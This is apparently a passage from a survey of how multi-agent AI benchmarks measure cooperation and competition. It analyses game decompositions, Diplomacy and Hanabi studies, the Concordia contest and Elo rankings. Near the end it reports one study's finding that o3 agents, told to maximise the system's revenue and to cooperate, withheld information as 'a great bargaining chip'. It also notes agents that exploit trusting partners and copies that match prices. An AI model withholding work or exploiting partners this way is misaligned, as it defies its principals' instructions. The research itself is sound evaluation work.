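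Suppose someone records Column's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma in a smaller unit that makes each number ten times larger. This gives neither player a reason to act differently, but the common part changes from 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 1 to 16.5, 25, 2.5 and 5.5. It is now highest when Row cooperates and Column defects, so a test based on it would score Column's exploitation of Row as ideal cooperation. A designer who awards points in a game can make a point count equally for both sides, but this is much harder when one agent saves its user time and the other saves its user money.

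Play in the full game also isn't the sum of play in the parts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a perfect agent cooperates in the common part and defects in the zero-sum part, but in the full game it has to choose between the two. Splitting the game removes what makes it difficult. A player can solve the full game by committing to cooperate if and only if the other player does, but this commitment achieves nothing in the common part, where both players want to cooperate anyway, or in the zero-sum part, where the joint payoff is always 0. An agent could therefore get full marks on both parts without being able to make or recognise such a commitment.

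Sometimes you can't even tell from an agent's choices which kind of game it is playing. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) finds that some games are strategically equivalent to both a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. Roughly, this means that a player who switches choices gains or loses the same amount in all three. Suppose two players can each pay 1 to give the other 3. Each is better off by 1 if it keeps its money, whatever the other does. The same is true in a common-interest game where a payment costs both players 1, and in a zero-sum game where a payment moves 1 from the payer to the other. A selfish agent refuses to pay in all three games. Refusing is good teamwork in the common-interest game and good competition in the zero-sum game, but it misses a joint gain in the original. The agent's refusals alone are therefore weak evidence of either ability.

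With more than two players, an evaluator can still split each player's payoff into the average payoff and the player's difference from it. But the coco value also relies on the result each side can guarantee by playing its best in a zero-sum game, and Kalai and Kalai note that this solution exists only for two players. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) proposes another value for strategic games, which matches the coco value for two players.

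### Value created and value claimed

A negotiation can give both scores from a single deal. Suppose A and B must divide two issues, X and Y. X is worth 8 to A and 2 to B, while Y is worth 2 to A and 8 to B. Without a deal, both get 0. The value they create is their total gain over no deal, and the value one of them claims is the part of that gain it keeps.

| Deal | A gets | B gets | Value created | A's share |
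|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| A takes X and B takes Y | 8 | 8 | 16 | 50% |
| A takes both issues | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

An evaluator who looked only at A's payoff would give the top rank to the deal in which A takes everything, although it creates no more value than the even split. A's gain from 5 to 8 by trading issues comes entirely from creating value, while its gain from 5 to 10 by taking both issues comes entirely from B. Likewise, in the game split, the trade raises the common part from 5 to 8 and leaves A's zero-sum part at 0, while taking everything leaves the common part at 5 and raises A's zero-sum part from 0 to 5.

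In this negotiation, A can't get more than 8 without lowering the total. If A takes half of Y as well as X, A gets 9 and B gets 4, so the total falls from 16 to 13. An evaluator can remove this conflict by letting the negotiators pay each other. A might agree to the trade only if B also pays 4, which leaves A with 12 and B with 4 but keeps the total at 16. The two scores can then vary separately, because the negotiators can bargain over the price without reducing the total.

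How hard the trade is to find also depends on what the negotiators know. If both can see all the values, a little arithmetic is enough, but if each sees only its own, they have to discover the trade through questions and offers. An agent that reveals its priorities makes the trade easier to find, but it also helps the other side judge how much to demand.

The evaluator has to count failed negotiations as 0, because an average over completed deals alone would favour an agent that demands everything and usually fails to reach a deal. Both scores also depend on the other negotiator, since a stubborn partner can block a good trade and a weak one can concede everything. Every agent therefore needs to face the same partners, including some it has never met.

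Value created has the same problem with units as the game split. One solution is to multiply the players' gains instead of adding them, a measure researchers call Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. The even split then scores 25, the trade scores 64, and the deal in which A takes everything scores 0. Making B's numbers ten times larger multiplies every product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the product also rewards fairness, since a deal that gives A everything scores no better than no deal.

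### Diplomacy with a reason to disarm

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command military units on a map of Europe, and the first to capture 18 territories called supply centres wins. Players can negotiate in private before each turn, and a player who gains centres can build more units. Meta's CICERO played the version with private negotiation.

In *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues argued that the standard game of Diplomacy is a poor test of cooperation. Since there is normally one winner, players can't all do better at once. Alliances help their members only at the expense of everyone else, and skilled players put much of their effort into deceiving and undermining others.

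The variant changes three rules. Each winter, players receive welfare points equal to their number of centres minus their number of units, so a player with five centres and two units gets three points. The game ends after a fixed number of years. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible, and nobody wins by conquest. All seven players can gain by disarming, but a player who disarms is easy to attack.

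Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified map with at least six players, disarmament can be stable in almost any year, because the other players can seize the centres of anyone who cheats. The earlier the players disarm, the more points they all get. But early disarmament leaves time for someone to rearm and attack, so the others must be able to coordinate a punishment. Players who wait until the last winter don't need this skill, but they score less. At least in this simplified game, better outcomes require more cooperative ability.

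The researchers tested models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They measured cooperation by having seven copies of a model play together for ten game years and calculating their Nash welfare. GPT-4 scored highest, while many models did no better than players that moved at random.

The second score was exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain against an agent's fixed way of playing. Calculating it exactly was too difficult, so the researchers built an exploiter. It played like GPT-4 until the other players had few units left or three in-game years had passed. Then a separate program, trained to play Diplomacy without messages, took over and captured centres. Near the end, the exploiter disarmed again to collect points. A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The language models went on disarming while their neighbours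 attacked, and they kept treating their attackers as peaceful.

Models could cooperate well with their own copies and still be easy to exploit, which a single score would have hidden. But exploitability measures only how well a model defends itself. The benchmark provides little evidence of how well the models attack, because the exploiter's attacks came from another program. The researchers had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well.

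The defensive failures could reflect weak cooperation or weak competition. Mukobi and colleagues treat the failure to punish attackers as a lack of cooperative ability, because cooperation can't survive among agents that never punish. But competing also involves protecting one's own payoff from an opponent. An evaluator could distinguish the two abilities by testing whether an agent can defend itself alone and whether it can organise a joint defence.

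The exploitability scores need careful interpretation. Adding a second exploiter lowered the score even though the two together conquered more of the map, because they had to share the gains and the score counted only the less successful exploiter. The researchers also ran only one game for each set of exploiters, so the scores are rough estimates.

### Seven stages of a tank game

*BattleAgentBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a series of tasks in Battle City, a game in which players drive tanks, shoot through walls and attack bases.

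| Stage | Players | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One tank | Reach a base |
| 2 | One tank | Reach a base among tanks that move and shoot at random |
| 3 | Two tanks on the same side | Destroy an enemy base and protect their own |
| 4 | Two tanks on opposite sides | Destroy the other's base and protect their own |
| 5 | Two teams of two | Destroy the other team's base and protect their own |
| 6 | Four tanks, each on its own side | Defeat all the others, with temporary alliances allowed |
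| 7 | Several teams of two | Defeat all the other teams, with temporary alliances allowed |

From stage 3 onwards, a tank earned one point for hitting another tank and five for hitting a base. The tested model's rivals ran on a fixed reference model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the 11 models, with 5.3 points in the cooperative stage 3 and 4.3 in the competitive stage 4. GPT-4o mini scored 3.3 and 1.3, and no other model scored above 1.8 in either stage. The results table misnumbers these two stages, so this reading assumes the table lists them in the usual order.

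Claude's scores don't show that it was better at cooperating than competing, because in stage 3 the researchers added up the points of two tanks running on the tested model, whereas in stage 4 one such tank faced an opponent. Driving skill also mattered a great deal. In these two stages, Claude moved in the right direction at least 90% of the time, and no other model did so more than 69% of the time. A model that can't find the enemy base will score badly however good its social skills are. The solo stages help detect this problem, because several models struggled in them even without a partner or rival.

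The researchers reran stages 5 to 7 without messages between tanks to learn more about cooperation. Claude's average fell from 7.2 to 4.9, which suggests that talking helped it. GPT-4o mini's average fell only from 4.1 to 3.8, and its stage 7 score doubled from 2 to 4. Eight of the other nine models scored higher without messages, so communication may have distracted them. These differences are uncertain because the researchers ran each stage only three times for commercial models and five times for open ones.

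Between stages 3 and 7, the benchmark changes the number of tanks, teams and bases as well as the players' interests. If an agent does worse in a later stage, the evaluator can't tell whether it struggled with competition or with a more crowded map.

### Counting teamwork and overlooking competition

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) includes both pure and mixed tasks. In four of its six scenarios, agents share a goal: writing a research proposal, building in the video game Minecraft, diagnosing database faults or writing code. The other two are bargaining and Werewolf, a game in which hidden werewolves kill villagers at night and the group votes each day on whom to expel.

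Each model received a task score for the result and a coordination score, which averages a language model's ratings of the agents' planning and communication. The two scores often diverged. In coding, GPT-3.5 had the highest coordination score of the five models and the lowest task score, while GPT-4o mini had the lowest coordination score and the highest task score. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B got 75 out of 100 for coordination and 0.21 for building. Agents that discuss a building at length but hardly build anything add little to the group's payoff, so the coordination score reflects the appearance of teamwork more than its results.

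It may not describe even that very accurately. When Zhu and colleagues compared the ratings with human judgements in Werewolf, people gave GPT-4o mini 3.61 out of 5 for communication and Llama 3.1 8B 2.62, while the automatic judge gave both 3. The researchers still concluded that the ratings agreed well with human judgements.

A third measure divides each task into milestones and averages the share of milestones that each agent contributed to. This penalises efficient teams. If five agents divide ten milestones so that each completes two alone, the team scores 20%, whereas it would score 100% if all five worked on every milestone. Zhu and colleagues found that this score fell as they added agents and attributed the fall to the difficulty of working in a larger group, but a sensible division of labour would also lower the score.

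The paper lists a competition score among its contributions, but the main results give only task and coordination scores, even for bargaining and Werewolf. In Werewolf, the tested model always plays the villagers against werewolves played by GPT-4o. The researchers chose the villagers because they depend on teamwork, whereas werewolves can often win through individual deception. The game therefore measures cooperation under attack. Having the tested model play the werewolves against a fixed set of villagers would better measure competitive ability.

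The bargaining results hardly distinguish the models, whose task scores all lie between 71.67 and 74.47. A language model assigns these scores using written criteria. In a task where every deal has a known value to each side, an evaluator could instead calculate how much value the agents create and how much each one claims.

Several later benchmarks focus on one kind of interaction. *MASBench* (October 2026) tests only collaboration, in reasoning, scheduling and game tasks where agents don't have all the information. CooperBench also covers only cooperation, while the Concordia scenarios are mixed-motive. An evaluator could combine a collaboration benchmark with a separate contest, but any gap between the scores might come from differences between the tasks. A negotiation with side payments avoids this problem because both scores come from the same deals.

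## Choosing partners and opponents

An agent's score in any task with other players depends on those players as much as on the agent. For example, a driver who pulls over to the right for an ambulance is a good partner in America but a dangerous one in India, where people drive on the left. An evaluator can choose from four kinds of partner: copies of the agent, players that follow a fixed script, a pool of agents it has never played with, and people.

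Copies of the agent being tested are the easiest partners to obtain, and the right ones if a company plans to run 20 copies of one coding agent on a job. They are almost useless as opponents, because their average payoff in a symmetric zero-sum game is 0 however well they play.

Scripted players give every agent the same test, and an evaluator can write one to probe a particular skill, such as dealing with a partner who cooperates until someone cheats. But developers can tune an agent to a script they know, and a script can't respond sensibly to anything its writer didn't foresee. Unfamiliar agents are harder to prepare for, but the result depends on which agents are in the pool. People are the best test of an agent that will work with people, but they are slow and expensive, and they learn from one game to the next.

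The choice of other players matters most when measuring cooperation. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why with two small games. In the zero-sum game, the agent plans for the worst case and expects a payoff of 3, but gets 7 when its human opponent makes a mistake. In the common-interest game, it assumes its human partner will play perfectly and expects 8, but both get 1 when the human makes a mistake. An agent that has played only with strong players can therefore beat weak ones, but may fail to cooperate with them.

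### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play tests an agent with copies of itself, and cross-play tests it with agents it was not built or trained with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose different levers, they get nothing. If they choose the same one, each gets a payoff of 1 for nine of the levers or 0.9 for the tenth.

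The nine better levers look alike, so two strangers who each pick one of them at random match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They do much better if both choose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out.

Suppose agent A always pulls the first lever, B always pulls the second, and C and D always pull the tenth. The table shows what each pair earns.

| | A | B | C | D | Average with strangers |
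|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A and B do best with their own copies and worst with strangers. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) define the self-play score of a group like this as the average of the diagonal, here 0.95, and the cross-play score as the average of all the other cells, here 0.15. The gap of 0.80 shows how heavily the agents rely on private conventions. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that agents cooperate well, because agents that fail with everybody have no gap. Wolski and colleagues therefore leave out agents that do badly in self-play.

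Cross-play scores also depend on which agents are in the pool. If two more agents that pull the first lever replaced C and D, A's average score with strangers would rise from 0 to 0.67, even though A would play as before.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to build five coloured stacks in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and had every pair trained with the same method play 10,000 games.

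| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard method with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard method with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

An evaluator who looked only at self-play would have rated the four methods equal. The agents trained with the standard method had invented codes that only their training partners knew. One agent used a hint about one colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play prevents many such codes by shuffling the colours separately for each agent during training, so the agents can't agree on a special meaning for any particular colour.

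Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading agent trained by self-play. Two people played each deck and met the agents in opposite orders, so neither agent benefited from easier cards or more practised partners. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance events in training. Playing well with such similar agents did not guarantee that it would play well with people. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a similar decline in three-player Hanabi, where Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with themselves, 17.36 with agents from other training runs and 12.18 with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players.

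Most researchers still build their cross-play pools by changing only the seed. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this makes the pool too uniform by training agents with 11 versions of Other-Play that differed in their technical settings. In Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Changing the seed was therefore enough for this method in this game. But every agent in the pool used Other-Play, so the result doesn't show how well they would play with people or with agents trained by a different method.

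Private codes seem to be less of a problem for language models. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 models play Hanabi in teams of two to five copies. The best averaged about 15 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players. For cross-play, the researchers put one copy of Grok 3 Mini in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. These mixed teams scored between the all-o4-mini teams, which averaged 11.3, and the all-Grok teams, which averaged 14.9.

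One possible reason is that language models learn from much the same human writing, so they interpret hints by their ordinary meaning. But the result comes from a single pair of models, both now old. A mixed team can also score higher just because the stronger player makes fewer mistakes with its own cards, which isn't evidence that the models understood each other. The prompt also affects scores a great deal. DeepSeek R1 scored 6 points with two players in an earlier benchmark, but 14.2 in the tests by Ramesh and colleagues.

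### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and both earn 20 points for each soup they serve. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot and wait for it to cook. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and trained two programs to imitate them, each on a separate set of games. They used one imitator as a training partner for some agents and kept the other for the test.

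Agents that trained only with other AI agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves. When paired with the test imitator, they struggled to match even a program that copied human play. Agents that trained with the first imitator did much better. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people.

A low score with a human-like partner might mean only that the partner plays badly. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another agent directly with the partner used in testing, to estimate how well any agent could do with it. Agents trained only with other AI agents scored far below that estimate, so the partner's mistakes did not fully explain their low scores. Other evaluators could use this control when comparing scores across partners of different strength.

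Newer work often combines several kinds of partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested Overcooked agents in cross-play, with programs that imitate people, and with 73 human participants who played with six agents in random order. It reports that its own training method led to better coordination than the existing methods.

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) provided a standard way to test social skills across many situations, including ones where interests conflict. Each test combines a substrate, which is the simulated world and its rules, with a background population of agents already in that world. The agents under test, called the focal population, can practise in the substrate but never meet the background agents before the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains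 that this isolates how well the focal population copes with unfamiliar agents, because it already knows the substrate.

The score is the average payoff of the focal agents. The evaluator draws them from a larger trained group, so a group of narrow specialists may do badly if the draw leaves out a specialist the others need. The background agents' payoffs don't count, so the focal agents can raise their score either by creating gains for everyone or by taking from the background agents. To tell cooperation from competition, an evaluator would have to record the payoffs of both focal and background agents.

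### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (NeurIPS 2025) applied Melting Pot's design to language models. It reports on a 2024 contest with 197 participants, in which 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as the agent's memory and the questions the model answered before the agent acted.

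The agents described their actions in ordinary language, and a program called the Game Master decided what happened next. There were five settings.

| Setting | Situation |
|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and some pubs close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Two to four merchants bargain over the price of fruit |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose between striking for higher pay and earning today's wage |
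| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and their elders must also satisfy their own villagers |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt |

Each agent played in two modes. In resident mode, copies of the agent made up most of the group, and a few background players joined to test whether the copies would keep cooperating among strangers. In visitor mode, the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the other players' conventions. The background players included naive altruists, stubborn players and some who cooperated only if others did. The final evaluation used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, some with uncooperative background players.

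An agent's score depended on how well it did for itself, which by design required cooperation in most scenarios. The organisers rescaled the scores so that 0 was the worst possible result in a scenario and 1 was the best. The average score was 0.426. In one scenario the agents came close to 0.9, but only five of them clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. The labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in the expected score. The best agents stood out from the baseline most in persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. However, with eight labels spread over 14 scenarios, it is hard to be sure that the skills,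 rather than something else about the scenarios, caused the difficulty.

Several teams said that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, which suggests that the teams had tuned their agents too closely to the practice set. The ranking also changed when the agents had different partners. The five best agents and the baseline played each other in a final round. The leader of the first round finished last on the contest's main ranking, below the baseline, and the agent that had been fourth won.

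The organisers used only one model so that richer teams would have no advantage. As a result, the scores are weak evidence of what today's leading models can do.

### Elo ratings and circular wins

The contest ranked its agents with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of A and B, the system predicts A's average result against B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

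Expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After a game, A's rating changes by the difference between the actual and the expected result, multiplied by a constant K:

New R_A = R_A + K × (actual result − expected result)

With equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 0.91. In the first round of the Concordia contest, the leader was only 24 points ahead of the eventual winner. Its expected result in a direct match was therefore 0.53, which makes the later reversal less surprising.

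A single rating per agent can't represent a cycle of wins, such as A always beating B, B always beating C, and C always beating A. Suppose all three start with an Elo rating of 1500, K is 32, and the evaluator updates the ratings only after every pair has played once. Each agent gains 16 points for its win and loses 16 for its loss, so all three stay at 1500. The ratings then predict that every match is even, although every result is certain. Someone who needs an agent to negotiate against B should choose A and avoid C, but can't tell this from the ratings.

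The makeup of the pool can also create a false leader. If the evaluator adds a second copy of C, B ranks first without having improved, because it now wins two of its three matches, while A wins only one and each C wins one and draws one.

The simplest remedy is to publish the full table of who beat whom. Evaluators who need a ranking can borrow rules from elections, as the Concordia organisers did alongside Elo. Copeland's method ranks agents by how many rivals each one beats. Ranked Pairs accepts the clearest wins first and skips any later result that would create a cycle. Maximal lotteries assign probabilities to agents so that no single agent beats the resulting mix on average.

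In the three-agent circle, maximal lotteries give each agent a probability of one third. If a second copy of C joins, the two copies share C's third, and A and B keep theirs. Copeland's method can be distorted in the same way as Elo, because B now beats two rivals and no other agent beats more than one.

The choice of ranking rule changed the contest's standings. In the first round, the eventual winner came fourth by Elo, second by Copeland's method and eighth by Ranked Pairs. In the final, all the rules gave the same top three, but the voting rules put the first-round leader fourth instead of last.

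None of these rankings measures how much value the agents create. If every agent in the contest had found twice as many joint gains, the Elo ratings could have stayed the same. Some participants complained that the ratings didn't always match their idea of cooperation. To measure cooperative ability, an evaluator also needs the payoffs.

### When the partners are copies

The overloaded job queue was one example of copies making the same choice. In the same August 2026 study, Anthropic found that when 30 agents based on one model started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents independently called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their payoffs.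 Copies also matched each other's prices in a simulated market.

This can push a self-play score up or down, depending on the task. Suppose two agents each choose between two options with equal probability. The table compares the average payoff per agent when they choose independently and when they always make the same choice. The last row uses the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier.

| Task | Independent agents | Copies that always choose alike |
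|---|---|---|
| Earn 1 by choosing the same option | 0.5 | 1 |
| Earn 1 by choosing different options | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.25 | 2 |

In the first task, copies appear to coordinate expertly without having any skill at predicting a partner. In the second, which resembles dividing up work, they appear unable to coordinate, although each might do well with a different partner.

Self-play can also hide an agent's readiness to exploit others. Two copies of an agent that cooperates for nine rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and defects in the tenth earn 28 points each, close to the 30 they would get from constant cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, which copies its partner's previous move, the agent earns 32 and leaves its partner with 27. An evaluator who saw only the copies would take it for a good cooperator that made one mistake. Copies that always make the same move never exploit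 each other, so their scores can't show how an agent treats a trusting stranger or copes with a dishonest one.

Anthropic expects agents to vary more in the real world, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. An evaluator can imitate some of this variety by giving copies different backgrounds, starting them at different times and adding models from other companies. But if a customer will run hundreds of identical copies from the same instructions, their tendency to act alike is part of the risk, so the test should preserve it.

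## Measuring the ability to cooperate apart from the willingness

Suppose two coding agents share a job, and one never sends a file that the other needs. It may have misread the request or lost track of it among fifty others, or it may have understood the request and kept the file anyway. The program stays unfinished either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. An agent that loses track of requests needs a simpler procedure, better tools or more training, while one that withholds files needs different instructions or incentives, and perhaps shouldn't work in a team at all.

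The wrong remedy can waste effort or do harm. Rewarding an agent for replying doesn't help if it can't keep up with its messages, and training an unwilling agent to negotiate better may only teach it to hold out for a better trade.

A joint result depends on both the agents' ability to cooperate and their willingness to do so. To separate the two, the evaluator has to change the setup and observe how the result changes, for example by taking over part of the agents' work or giving them a stronger reason to cooperate.

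### A task in which sharing is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) took over part of the agents' work. They first built a setting in which agents lose nothing by helping others. Ten agents, all running on the same model, work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as one department's budget, and each agent starts with a different set of them. An agent always has two open tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. It earns $10,000 for each task it submits and then receives a new one.

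The agents take turns in random order. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A public directory shows which agents hold which pieces. The sender of a piece keeps a copy, so sharing does not change its own revenue. Every agent has instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

In perfect play, an agent asks every holder for every piece it lacks, answers every request, and submits each task as soon as it can. A task then takes two rounds, one for asking and one for submitting. Ten agents with two tasks each finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in the whole game. The researchers ran a program that followed this policy and used its average of 204 tasks as the ceiling. The average exceeded 200 because pieces spread through the group over time, so agents had to ask for fewer of them.

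None of the eight models came close. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most tasks, 161, while GPT-4.1-mini completed only 12. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, about a third as many as the weaker o3-mini. These models all date from 2025, so the method now matters more than the ranking.

### Taking over half of the exchange

A low total doesn't show whether the agents failed to ask, answer or submit. Yadav and colleagues therefore ran two more versions. In one, the system sent every necessary request each round, and the agents had to answer requests and submit tasks. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents had to ask and submit. The table gives the results as percentages of the ceiling.

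| Model | No automation | Automated requests | Automated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the clearest case of a model willing to cooperate but not able to. Its agents shared readily when the system made the requests, but did badly when they had to make their own, even though every request got an answer. Claude Sonnet 4 had the same weakness to a lesser degree. GPT-4.1-mini struggled in both versions. Without automation, its agents submitted only 11% of the tasks for which they already had all four pieces.

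The o3 agents seem to have been unwilling to cooperate rather than unable. They completed nearly all the possible tasks when replies were automatic, so they knew how to ask and submit. But when they only had to answer requests and submit, they completed 15%. The private notes that agents wrote before acting also suggest unwillingness. The researchers searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found them in 39.3% of o3's notes but in none from Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip".

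Such notes may justify a choice more than they explain it. Unwillingness to share also can't account for everything o3 did wrong. Without automation, its agents submitted only 45% of the tasks they had all the pieces for, compared with 100% when replies were automatic, and failing to submit a task doesn't withhold anything from other agents.

### Clear steps and small payments

Yadav and colleagues next tried to improve the results without automating anything. In one version, they told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit at once. In another, they paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for every piece it shared truthfully. The table shows the average number of completed tasks.

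| Model | Original instructions | Explicit steps | Payment for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 |

The payment nearly tripled o3's output. It gave the agents no new information about how to do the task, so they must already have been able to do much better.

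The researchers conclude more broadly that explicit steps help models that lack competence, while payments help those that withhold cooperation. Among these six models, only o3 fits that pattern well. GPT-5-mini looked unwilling in the automated runs, yet it gained more from the explicit steps than from the payment, as did o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked willing but unskilled, yet the steps raised its output only from 62 tasks to 75, compared with the 176 it completed when the system made the requests.

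The explicit steps are a poor test of competence because they include an order to share. They also correct a possible mistake about what helps. An agent that is willing and able to help might still hold back information because it believes bargaining will make the whole group more productive. One clear sentence might be enough to correct that belief, whereas an unwilling agent might look for a way around the instruction.

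The task may also have encouraged bargaining. Sharing a piece has no immediate effect on an agent's revenue, but holding it back could benefit the agent later if others will trade for it. The prompt displayed a board with every agent's revenue, which encourages comparison. When the researchers hid the board, some public messages and the agents' earlier notes, GPT-5-mini's output rose by 49% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%. Because they hid all three together, the effect of the board alone is unknown.

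### Unwilling or overloaded?

Yadav and colleagues class both o3 and o3-mini as models that choose not to share, but the evidence is much weaker for o3-mini. Without automation, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests and reached half of the ceiling. Its score fell to 17% only when the system made the requests automatically, which should have made the task easier. A model unwilling to share should have done badly in both versions, as o3 did.

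Overload could explain the fall. The system requested each missing piece from every agent listed as holding it, and repeated the requests each round until the piece arrived. An agent that had been handling a few requests from other agents might then have faced a long list, much of it repeated.

The appendices contain some support for this. The share of ready tasks that o3-mini's agents submitted fell from 95.4% to 60.7% when requests became automatic. Agents that don't submit their own finished tasks are probably confused or overloaded. The search also found language about withholding or leverage in only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes. Those notes came from runs that averaged only 27 completed tasks, so such language was rare even when the group was doing badly.

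Missed submissions explain only part of the fall. If the agents had submitted every ready task, they would have completed about 58 instead of 35, still far below the original 103. They might have completed a few more, since each submission brings a new task, but many pieces evidently didn't arrive. The reported response rate fell from 94.6% to 76.5%, and each task needs four pieces. If an agent needs all four from others and each arrives with a probability of 0.946, the complete set arrives 80% of the time. With a probability of 0.765, it arrives only 34% of the time. Repeated requests soften this effect, but a small decline in replies, whatever its cause, can still greatly reduce the number of finished tasks.

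The response rates themselves are uncertain. Another appendix table gives o3-mini's rate without automation as 70.5%, for what seem to be the same runs, since the numbers of tasks and messages match. If that figure is comparable with the 76.5%, o3-mini didn't become less responsive. The metric is also odd for the perfect-play program, which answers every request but has a response rate of 85% in a group of 20 agents, perhaps because the system ignores duplicate replies.

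The 20-agent runs don't settle the question of overload. The researchers report that o3-mini's "pipeline efficiency", the share of ready tasks submitted, fell from 95.4% to 46.8% when they doubled the group. But the 20-agent figures for all eight models are actually the number of completed tasks divided by 400, the theoretical maximum. On that measure, o3-mini went from 51.4% with ten agents to 46.8% with twenty, so the larger group hardly hurt it. This isn't strong evidence against overload either, because a larger group also has more agents to answer requests.

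Overload or confusion therefore seems a better explanation for o3-mini than a settled refusal to share, though the experiment can't prove it. Its 92% with automated replies doesn't help decide between these explanations, because the agents didn't have to answer anyone. To test them, an evaluator could vary the number of requests and keep the rest of the task the same, or send each request only once and to one holder. Another test would be to pay for replies in the automated-request version. If payment restored the score, that would show the agents had been able to cope with the load.

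To test whether more capable models cooperate less, the researchers compared each model's output with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.16, but with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Total output also depends on both skill and willingness, so an evaluator would need to remove the effect of general ability before attributing any of it to cooperation.

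### When talking takes time

Messages in that experiment took up no game time. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) gave teams a limited amount of real time, so every discussion left less time for work. In one of its two environments, agents explore a game world, collect resources and make tools. The more valuable resources require better tools and several agents in the right place at the same moment. For each attempt to collect a resource, the researchers recorded whether it failed because of place, timing or a missing prerequisite such as a tool.

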